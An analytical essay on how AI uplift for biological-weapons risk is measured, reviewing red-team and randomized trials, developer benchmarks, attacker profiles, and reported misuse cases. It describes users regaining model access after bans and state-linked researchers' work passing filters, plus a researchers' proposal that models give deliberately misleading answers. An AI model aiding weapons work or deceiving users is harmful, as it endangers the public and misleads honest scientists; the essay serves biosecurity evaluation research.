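The first was a RAND red-team exercise in which small teams played attackers and wrote plans (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). The main comparison had 12 teams of three people, and each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight teams had a model as well as the internet, and four had only the internet. Three more teams with different backgrounds brought the total to 15. Experts scored how feasible the plans were, but nobody tried to carry them out. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not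 measurably change the risk".

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between plans. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

OpenAI ran a larger trial. According to the summary quoted in *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, half of its 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and the other half had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4 on tasks that covered the process from beginning to end. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy,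 too small to be conclusive.

People in both studies could question the models repeatedly, and RAND's teams had weeks to do so, yet neither study found a significant benefit. These results count against the idea that extended use alone makes a model dangerous.

Both studies could easily have missed a moderate uplift because their samples were small. With eight teams compared against four, RAND had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. If OpenAI split each group of 50 evenly, the threshold within each group was about 0.8, which is still large. The models are also out of date. RAND tested those available in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested GPT-4, which came out the same year.

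Later trials have given mixed results. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. An eight-week laboratory trial, however, found no significant improvement in completing the tasks. Chan and colleagues, who contrast the two trials, warn against comparing the sizes of such effects directly because the studies measure different things.

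Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, also studied written plans, but with a more careful design. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. Another had only the internet, and a third had the model from the start. This let the researchers separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The experts who graded the plans didn't know which group had written each one.

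By one measure, plans written with the model's help sometimes contained instruction as good as an expert teacher's. But the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. This fits the view that a model can give good answers without helping people much more than the internet would. There may still have been some uplift in biology, because the researchers counted only effects that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

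## The case that the number of turns is not the main flaw

Some critics think biology benchmarks are designed around the wrong tasks and the wrong users. If they are right, a longer conversation about the wrong task with the wrong user measures the risk no better than a single question does. Scoring every message in a month-long conversation between the pupil and a model about pale seedlings, for example, would not show whether she could run a farm, or what a trained agronomist would do with the same model. Few critics state the objection this bluntly, and many would welcome longer tests too. But developers have limited time before a release, so it matters which flaw they fix first.

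### What developers test and what they publish

In their June 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg asked whether developers' tests could show that a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Closed questions with automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public benchmarks. Two years later, they clearly outscored the experts on most of these tests, often with near-perfect marks. The main exception was the VCT.

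Like Li and colleagues, Ho and Berg consider a low score reassuring but a high one ambiguous, because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. They didn't conclude that amateurs could now do that work. For LAB-Bench's protocol questions, for example, models had to find errors that the test's makers had inserted into published protocols. Someone working from a published protocol can look up the correct version, so it's unclear what real difficulty these questions represent, and spreading them over ten messages wouldn't make it clearer.

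Other tests may come closer to real work, but developers publish too little about them for outsiders to tell. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a fivefold improvement over the internet as its threshold for significant additional risk. The internet baseline was 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. Anthropic published neither the scoring rubric nor the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether a score that high was possible. Ho and Berg accept that some details are too dangerous to publish but doubt that this explains every omission. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any individual test. Four other developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they tested for biological risk.

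People who doubt that models add much danger point to obstacles that written tests barely measure. Laboratory work requires tacit manual skill and well-equipped facilities, which are expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg find some merit in both objections, but they suspect the first is somewhat overstated, since expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles. On the second, they note that many people already have access to suitable facilities. They think the tests gave no strong evidence that models could help amateurs build a weapon, largely because the tests revealed so little. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule the danger out.

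Anterola and colleagues describe a similar gap a year later. Models score near the maximum on questions about the early, informational part of a weapons project and are still improving on tests of practical knowledge, but the help they give across a whole project remains low and uncertain. A project is limited by its hardest stages, which are currently physical, so better information may change the real risk very little.

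That conclusion depends on whether one measures the absolute or the relative change in the chance of success. Suppose the ten questions in the earlier example lead up to physical work that succeeds 2% of the time. Someone who relies on a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, and who catches no errors, completes everything about 0.2% of the time. With perfect answers, the chance is still only 2% because the physical work usually fails, but it is about nine times as high. If many people are trying, that increase matters even when each of them will probably fail.

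### Novices or trained scientists

Developers don't agree on whom their tests should represent. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", while Microsoft's covers both people with a science education and experts with doctorates. At least three of the policies don't describe an attacker. This vagueness makes it unclear how to score a model that tries a problem repeatedly, because the choice between counting success within five attempts or within a hundred depends on how much time and money the attacker is assumed to have.

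The best-known public trials have mostly recruited novices. In TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that people working on these risks focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. An eight-week laboratory trial, in which models didn't significantly help novices finish their tasks, prompted the stronger objection that trials of novices address the wrong question, even when their results are clear.

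Trained scientists know what to ask, can often tell a good answer from a bad one, and may already have the skills and equipment to use it. They should therefore benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, scientists may have had similar help for years, so a developer who waits for that result learns of the risk late. Some past attackers also had advanced training. People with graduate degrees led the biological program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and a senior biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States.

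In the ten-step example, a scientist would catch more wrong answers than a novice and discard fewer right ones. But a scientist also needs less help, so it isn't obvious who gains more. OpenAI's 2024 trial offers weak evidence that scientists do. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten among biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 among students, though neither gain was statistically conclusive. Anthropic has since run trials with expert teams, but Anterola and colleagues point out that these trials follow no common standard and that outsiders can't replicate them.

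The main objection to focusing on experts is that there are far more novices. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled this trade-off in *Who Should We Fear More*. In their model, an attacker has to complete a chain of independent steps. More capable attackers are more likely to complete each step, but there are far fewer of them. If an attack happens, the attacker is probably highly capable, because an advantage at every step compounds. As the chain gets shorter, however, less capable attackers quickly become the more likely source.

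A hypothetical example shows how abrupt the switch can be. Suppose novices outnumber trained biologists by 1,500 to 1, the same small share of each group wants to do harm, and novices pass each step 30% of the time and biologists 80%. With ten steps, a successful attacker is about 12 times as likely to be a biologist as a novice. With five steps, the attacker is about 11 times as likely to be a novice. If there are still ten steps but a model raises the success rate per step to 50% for novices and 90% for biologists, the attacker is about four times as likely to be a novice. So scientists can be the first to benefit from a model even if most of the added risk eventually comes from novices.

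Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe an Institute for Security and Technology poll of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors, including states as well as individuals. The poll only records opinions, but it suggests that the novice trials aren't simply testing the wrong people.

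### Agents that operate specialized tools

The dispute assumes that novices and experts need different kinds of help. Biosecurity researchers used to divide the risks from AI the same way. They expected language models to "raise the floor" by giving novices access to knowledge, and specialized biology models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, to "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design more dangerous things. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organization GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that this division is breaking down.

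Agents based on language models can now write code and operate specialized biology software. A novice can have an agent run software they couldn't have used themselves, and an expert can use the same agent to try many more designs. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, an agent that completes some of the steps leaves fewer for the person, which shifts the risk toward less capable attackers. In a small demonstration, an AI engineer with no biology background used a coding agent to repeat, in one weekend, a modification of a biology model that had taken an expert several weeks. However, the engineer had access to published code that the expert had lacked.

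Righetti and colleagues say that most leading developers test whether their models give out dual-use information or help people operate biology software, but don't appear to test systematically whether the models help people modify such software or build new versions. Making the test conversations longer would not by itself close this gap, because the gap is in which tasks are tested. The size of the risk is uncertain because a shortage of good biological data may limit what new software can do, however well an agent writes code.

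Agents also make the number of turns a poor measure of how much help someone gets. A person can send one message and leave an agent to work for hours, as in Reflection's design task. Another person can exchange a hundred messages with a chatbot about a single misunderstanding. Counting the user's messages would wrongly rank the second person as having received more help.

### Five cases of real use

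Records of how people use a model are another source of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In all five cases, they had access that Anthropic's regional restrictions should have prevented.

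In one case, the user was a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some of them with ties to military institutions. In May 2026, requests that Anthropic's filter blocked drew attention to the platform, and the company closed the accounts. The operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the research. In another case, a scientist at a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the scientist received mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis.

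A user seeking money for research at a state-associated laboratory got much more help in much less time. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The last two cases involved researchers in state-supported programs, one of whom wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. The filters let most of their work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from learning to make known weapons. The company later banned both accounts.

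These cases fit the view that tests concentrate on the wrong users and tasks. The people involved were working scientists, and safeguards built with novices in mind did little to stop some of them. They wanted study plans, data analysis and grant applications, whereas the three most common benchmarks mostly cover facts, figures, sequences and faulty protocols. Longer use did not bring more help either. An hour with a strong model produced a complete research proposal, while weeks with weak models produced mostly clerical work. But these two cases involved different models and tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of length, and much work remains between a well-written proposal and a successful experiment.

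The cases are weaker evidence of how common such users are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, not typical. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search that starts from institutions will find scientists and miss a beginner working alone at home. Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models for significant dual-use work, but not that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

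### Task, user and length

Someone who thinks single questions understate the risk can accept nearly all of this, because a tester can change the task, the user or the length of use while keeping the other two fixed. James Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, and lists prior knowledge of the field separately from available time. A novice or a virologist may have an afternoon or a year. Testers have good reason to replace an unrealistic benchmark question, but not to assume that one answer to a better question would capture what someone could get from weeks of use.

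Ho and Berg warn that even laboratory trials could overestimate uplift if the practice task is too easy, or if participants start with equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. But they also think such trials could underestimate it, because real attempts can last much longer and the people behind them may be more determined.

The flaws may be impossible to rank, because the value of a longer conversation depends on the user. In the ten-step example, a novice who caught half of the wrong answers but discarded a tenth of the right ones gained nothing from the conversation and still finished 11% of the time. A scientist who caught 90% of the wrong answers and discarded only 2% of the right ones would finish 47% of the time with the same model. A researcher who tested only novices like this one would conclude that the number of turns makes no difference.

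## What novices achieved with hours of model access at a computer

The rates at which people catch and discard answers in that example are invented. Zhang and colleagues gave novices real benchmark questions, some with access to several models and some with only the internet, and let them work for up to 13 hours on the longest task. They also ran the models alone on the same benchmarks, so their trial is one of the few that allow us to compare a model's single answer with what a novice gets from hours of using it.

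### Who took part and what they did

All 57 participants counted as biology novices, based on the backgrounds they reported. Ten made up a "non-STEM" group. Most of them had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, though two had studied computing. Over two months, these ten answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. This "within-subjects" design compares each person's results with models to their own results without, so someone who is good at puzzles raises the scores both with and without models. However, what people learn from a model on one question may help them on the next question without a model, which would make the trial understate the uplift.

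The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the coding and design tasks, typically one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. Individual differences don't cancel out in this "between-subjects" design, so with about 15 people on each task, a few strong programmers in one group could shift its average a lot.

Participants had up to 90 minutes per question on four of the eight benchmarks: the VCT, its sister test on human pathogens (HPCT), a similar test of molecular biology techniques (MBCT) and LAB-Bench. They had four hours for each question from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very hard questions, and six hours for each problem in World Class Biology, which asks for short written answers. The limit was five hours for each of the three programming tasks in ABC-Bench, which include work with simulated laboratory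 equipment. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), models alone already match or exceed experts on some of these tasks. Only Long-Form Virology allowed the full 13 hours, with two hours to study a scientific paper and up to 11 for a six-part design exercise.

The limit was therefore an hour and a half for 168 of the 210 tasks, which is still very different from how these benchmarks normally work. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025), a co-author of the trial, calls the VCT "pretty limited" because it measures only single-turn conversations.

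Assisted participants could freely use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models. They sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once an hour, they could request a report from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web on its own. They used it in 37.5% of assisted tasks. The control group had ordinary web search without Google's AI summaries. Every 30 minutes, participants in both groups submitted their best guess and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out or when they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

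### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This number is an odds ratio, which isn't quite the same as a ratio of accuracies. If p is the share of questions that someone gets right, then

odds = p / (1 − p)

The assisted novices were about 3.6 times as accurate as the controls, not 4.16 times, because 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. The paper reports a change from "approximately 5% to over 17%", which fits a starting accuracy slightly below 5%.

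The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies only because both accuracies are low. If the controls had scored 50%, the same odds ratio would have put the assisted group at 81%, only 1.6 times as high. With the controls at 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27% with models, so even at the top of that range assisted novices would get nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong.

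The researchers adjusted the 5% and 17% for variability in the data, so these figures don't match the plain averages below, most of which are higher. A dash in the table means the paper shows the score only in a chart or not at all. World Class Biology is missing for the same reason.

| Benchmark | Internet only | With models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
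| HPCT (human pathogens) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | – | 25.3% | 49.2% (best) | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 63.3% (best) | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |
| ABC-Bench (one of three tasks) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The assisted group did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the tests with several correct statements per question, its answers were also closer to the answer key at every checkpoint, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the gain.

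The widest gap in the table, on the ABC-Bench task, comes from very few people. The averages match seven successes out of nine with models and one out of six without. If the task was pass or fail, one fewer success in the assisted group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Models also helped on a second ABC-Bench task, but nobody in either group scored on the third.

Assisted novices scored above the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one, and below it on the molecular biology test. But the experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the three tests in the table that have an expert score. So a beginner with models and plenty of time can outscore a specialist who has neither. This is relevant to misuse because someone planning harm may have plenty of time, but it doesn't show that models made up for the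 whole difference in expertise.

### Hours of use against a single answer

On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% answering each question once. Novices who could question that model and others for 90 minutes scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 63.3% and 42.2%. The VCT probably followed the same pattern. One of the models available to participants, o3, had scored 43.8% on the full test, while the assisted novices scored 27.7% on the 60 questions in the trial. Anyone who had used the best model's single-turn score to predict novices' scores on these tests would have greatly overestimated the risk.

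The formula for the ten-step task gives a rough estimate of how many right answers the users lost. If participants started from the best model's answers on the molecular biology test and never corrected an error, they would have had to discard 49% of the right answers to end up at 25.3%. If they did correct some errors, they must have discarded even more. In the British medical trial, users also left out about half of the right answers the models gave them.

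But some participants may never have received the right answer. The standalone models were prompted to find every correct statement, and a person typing a question may not make that clear. One participant complained that a model had looked for the best answer instead of all the possible ones. Another, on the molecular biology test, had a model write out a procedure and then checked which of the options appeared in it. This is a sensible approach, but under the all-or-nothing rule a single omission makes the whole answer wrong. In such cases, the gap between model and user comes partly from how the model was prompted.

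The comparison also puts the participants at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues picked the best model on each benchmark after seeing the scores, and a novice can't know in advance which model that will be. The participants compare much better with the average model. On the pathogen test they scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%, so the average single-turn score predicted theirs almost exactly there. Across the four benchmarks with expert baselines, the assisted novices averaged 27.0%, higher than the average for standalone models.

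The models' refusals may have made the novices look better in that comparison. On Long-Form Virology, the researchers scored each refusal as zero, and two of the four models they tested refused most or all of the prompts. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer most of the pathogen test when SecureBio ran it. If the researchers also scored refusals as zero on that test, the models' average there understates what they know, too.

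Participants' scores varied widely around these averages. On the benchmarks with expert baselines, the better half of the assisted performers averaged 50.3%. The overall average was 27.0%, so the other half must have averaged about 4%, if both halves count equally. Splitting people by their results exaggerates the difference, because the top half includes some people who were just lucky. But if even part of the difference is real, some novices got far more out of the same models than others did, and the average is a poor guide to how well the most capable ones can do.

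The results on Humanity's Last Exam are the exception, and they support the case against single-turn tests. Assisted novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average one. The researchers suggest that back-and-forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the trial used only 18 questions from this benchmark. A score of 27.8% is five right answers, about one more than the best model got.

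A few participants also found questions from this exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. And it isn't clear that the questions were open-ended. The paper describes the format as short-answer in one place and single-choice in another, and one assisted participant's notes refer to "answer choice C".

### What more time added

On most benchmarks, the assisted group's answers improved from one checkpoint to the next, as they should if an extended interaction gives people something that a short one doesn't. Their scores rose on the pathogen test, World Class Biology and the ABC-Bench task in the table, among others, while the controls' scores stayed largely flat. The controls had just as much time to think, so time alone doesn't explain the improvement. Scale AI also reports that the advantage of having models often grew as people spent longer on a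 task. These results are the best evidence in the trial that one exchange with a model understates what a user can eventually get from it.

The first checkpoint, however, came after 30 minutes, when participants could already have exchanged many messages with several models, so the curves can't show how good the first answer was. Participants also stopped when they felt stuck, so the later averages may come from a smaller, less typical group. On the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench, the final scores were still well below what the best model achieved with one answer.

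Model access did not significantly change scores on the longest task, Long-Form Virology, where the assisted group scored 53.4% and the controls 58.2%. The two groups tied on the first of the task's six parts. The assisted group did better on the fourth, and the controls did better on the second, third and fifth. The assisted group's performance also declined slightly over time, contrary to the general trend.

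Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave all participants the key scientific paper behind the task, so participants had to understand the right source but didn't have to find it. The models didn't get the paper and had to find suitable literature. One control participant wrote that a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that required more searching, though it would have made the work faster.

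This explanation is reasonable, but the trial didn't include a group that worked without the paper, so it couldn't test it. Chance could also have hidden a real benefit. With 15 people split about evenly, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.6 standard deviations. Models may also help less when a task is long and each part builds on earlier ones, as in the experiments where models did worse on long jobs than on the same steps taken separately.

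The researchers also left a required element out of their instructions for the last part, which was worth three of the ten points, and graded participants on the other seven. This mistake affected both groups equally, so it doesn't explain why they scored about the same. But it makes their scores hard to compare with those of standalone models, which the researchers graded on all ten points.

Scale AI says that the largest gaps between assisted and unassisted novices appeared on longer, more complex tasks. The five-hour ABC-Bench task in the table fits this pattern, but Long-Form Virology, the only task with a limit of more than six hours, doesn't. If the benefit of a model kept growing with time, one would expect the largest effect there. The trial therefore suggests that 90 minutes or a few hours with a model can help more than half an hour does, but it provides no evidence that a whole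 day or more helps further.

### Checking, deferring and being sure

To study how participants worked, the researchers used a language model to label the participants' notes without showing it which group had written them. In 83.1% of cases, assisted participants described checking a model's output. In 80.5%, they had asked a model directly for the answer. A person could do both, by asking for the answer and then checking it. Conversation is supposed to help people catch errors in this way, as when one participant on the VCT noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other and turned to outside sources to find out which was right.

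Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices relied on the models too little, which would help explain why they often did worse than the models alone. That fits the ten-step example, but the link between deference and scores is only a correlation, and it comes from questions on which the models did better than most novices could. Deferring to a model that is usually wrong would presumably lower a person's score.

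A novice who copied a model's answer every time would get the model's score, so the single-turn score would be accurate for that person. If deference really is the best strategy for a novice, anyone who second-guessed the model would tend to score lower.

Assisted participants were more confident than the controls at every checkpoint, and many gave a final confidence rating between 90 and 100. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for controls who were equally sure. A confident wrong answer on a test scores no worse than a wrong guess, but someone who is certain of a wrong answer in a real project has no reason to check it and will discover the mistake later, if at all.

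The labels are less reliable as evidence of why models helped, because some of the estimated effects are hard to reconcile with the raw counts. Major error corrections rose by an estimated 37 points with model access, but only 16.9% of the assisted participants and 10.3% of the controls had at least one. Frustration became an estimated 39 points more common, but only 31.2% of the assisted participants expressed any.

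The researchers caution that the raw counts aren't meant for comparing the groups. Their estimates come from statistical models that adjust for differences between participants and between questions, and these adjustments could explain part of the discrepancy. Still, the estimated effect sizes deserve little weight. The evidence that assisted answers were about 38 words longer is firmer, because counting words takes no judgment. Assisted answers were also slightly less clear, and the researchers think they often contained text written by a model.

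### What the notes reveal about safeguards

The trial's most quoted finding after the fourfold gain is that 89.6% of assisted participants, in the words of the paper's abstract, "reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use-relevant information despite safeguards". The evidence is weaker than this wording suggests, because the 89.6% are those who didn't mention trouble with safeguards, and the researchers hadn't asked them about it. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone, and the researchers used the labeling model to look for complaints about refusals or safety filters. It found them in 10.4% of cases.

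Participants who didn't mention a difficulty may still have had one. But the instructions invited them to describe specific occasions when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, so a serious and frequent obstacle would probably have come up more often. The percentages also don't seem to be shares of participants, since they all fit a total of 77 and the whole trial had 57 participants. The unit may have been one person's work on one benchmark.

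A separate label for model refusals is even harder to interpret. It appears for 24.7% of the assisted participants but also for 22.1% of the controls, who had no model that could refuse them. The label may partly record cases where the labeling model itself refused to read the notes. If so, some notes in the 89.6% may never have been properly checked.

Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of models in biology. The participants were answering test questions, and none was trying to build a weapon. The trial therefore shows that the models of 2025 would usually discuss this kind of material, but not how they would have responded to someone whose requests revealed a harmful purpose. Developers have also changed their safeguards since then.

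The researchers also argue that plausible but wrong answers could deter misuse better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. The participants' overconfidence gives this idea some support, since many didn't notice when an answer was wrong. But no group in the trial received deliberately misleading answers. Such answers would also mislead honest scientists who asked the same questions.

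### How far the results apply

The fourfold gain depends heavily on the ten people in the non-STEM group. They produced nearly 400 answers, or about 39 each, going by the paper's figures for how many participants worked on each task. The researchers can be fairly confident that models helped these ten people, but not that another ten would have gained the same amount.

The participants were also not typical beginners. Although they were novices in biology, some had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. One person who worked on LAB-Bench without models mentioned past laboratory work. People who had never used a model for anything difficult would probably have gained less. On the other hand, although participants received $28 or $50 an hour, the researchers say that most of those who did the written tasks had no financial incentive to perform well. Someone with a strong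 personal motive might have tried harder and persisted longer.

Everyone knew who had access to models, because no placebo for a chatbot exists, and this could have inflated the difference between the groups. One control participant wrote that the questions "would have been way easier with an LLM", and people who feel they lack the right tool may give up sooner. The researchers logged every use of a model on their platform, but they can't rule out that some controls used one elsewhere, which would have made the difference look smaller. Some LAB-Bench questions were available online with their answers, and the researchers relied on participants not to look them up.

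Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the trial, and the researchers added it to reflect what people could really use. Only 11% of participants tried it, and it had no significant effect on the results. The models' age matters more, since all of them are now well over a year old. Newer ones do much better on the VCT, but it's unclear whether novices using them would improve as much or fall further behind the models.

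All the tasks took place on a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that the trial measured how people find information, reason and design protocols, which models were already good at, but not whether people could carry out an experiment. Chan and colleagues also think that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

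The trial also did not isolate the effect of conversation, because no group of novices was limited to a single answer. The controls had no models, so the odds ratio of 4.16 measures the value of models compared with the internet, not the value of many messages compared with one. The comparison with standalone models doesn't isolate the effect either, because the two sides differed in who wrote the prompts, which models they used and how many messages they sent. On the molecular biology test, people who asked the best model once and copied its reply might have scored about twice as high as those who spent up to 90 minutes in conversation.

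## What novices achieved with weeks of model access in a laboratory

Someone can answer a written test by copying a model's reply, but in a laboratory they still have to turn the reply into an experiment, which can fail even if the reply was right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest randomized trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Participants who had eight weeks with the models did no better on the main measure than those who had only the internet.

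### Eight weeks in a stocked laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Still, half came from biological fields, and about four in five were undergraduates.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could run several at once. It got new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the study ended. The models ran without their safety filters, so the filters can't explain any lack of help. The control group could search the web, read papers and forums, and watch videos, but Active Site blocked AI tools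 on its devices and network. Neither group could ask another person for advice.

There were 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total, 12 times the longest limit in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Participants could use the models only during sessions and were not allowed to study the subject at home. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

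The five tasks were accurate pipetting, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production were the "core" tasks because together they model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and designed the tasks so that work on one did not feed into the next.

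Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out what the equipment was for and choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. These conditions gave an adviser many opportunities to help. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff who scored them didn't know which group each came from.

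### Few people finished

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit from the models and found no sign of one (p = 0.759). The table shows Active Site's published success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
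| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Most of the experts and forecasters surveyed before the results were known had expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 77 respondents were biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

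With so few successes, however, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. The percentages in the table imply that 14 people with models produced the virus, compared with nine in the control group. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so these people needed only the DNA task to complete the whole sequence. Four of the 14 with models succeeded at it, as did five of the nine in the control group. The trial therefore gives little reason to think models made people worse at the whole sequence, and it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

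The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded (p = 0.059). The odds ratio is about 1.8, compared with 4.16 for the written tasks in Zhang and colleagues' trial. People with models also reached the goal about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

Among the 128 participants who followed the attendance rules, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But this comparison excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and having a model could have affected who stayed. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

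The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a slightly lower chance of success, no effect or a substantially higher one. The estimated probability that access helps at all is about 86%.

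The same analysis gives a slightly lower factor, 1.32, for the three core tasks together. There is no sign that the advantage compounded as it did in the ten-step example, where a modest advantage on each question grew into a very large ratio over the whole task, but the intervals are too wide to rule this out. One likely reason for the lack of visible compounding is that the model group had no advantage in finishing the DNA task, which stopped most people in both groups.

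The model group looks better when the tasks are broken into steps. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead on every step except the last one of the DNA task. These leads aren't independent evidence, though, since someone who gets started on a task because of a model is counted at the first step and at every later step they reach. An advantage at the first step could therefore produce a lead at most of the later ones.

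The step counts still suggest that models helped people start tasks and get further into them. Whether that matters depends on what would have happened after the eight weeks. People who had got further might have finished. But if models mainly saved time, the control group might have caught up, and finishing six days earlier may not matter to someone planning harm.

### How people used the models

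Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or almost 900 over the trial for someone who attended every session, so a lack of conversation doesn't explain the small benefit. They spent more time with the models than with any single website and made fewer web searches than the control group.

Some novices hardly used the models, while others used them heavily. If longer interactions reliably brought more help, the heavy users should have done better. The researchers tested this only for cell culture, where they found no significant link between the amount of use and success. The estimate leaned toward heavy users doing better, but the interval was so wide that the researchers could have missed a real link. The heavy users also included both people who were making the most of a model and people who kept asking because nothing was working.

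Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource more often than any single model. People who liked models may have split their answers among several, which would favor YouTube in this count. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some skills better than text does, such as working without contaminating a sample or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A model could in principle help judge cell health from a photograph, but 40% of the group with model access never uploaded an image. Those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

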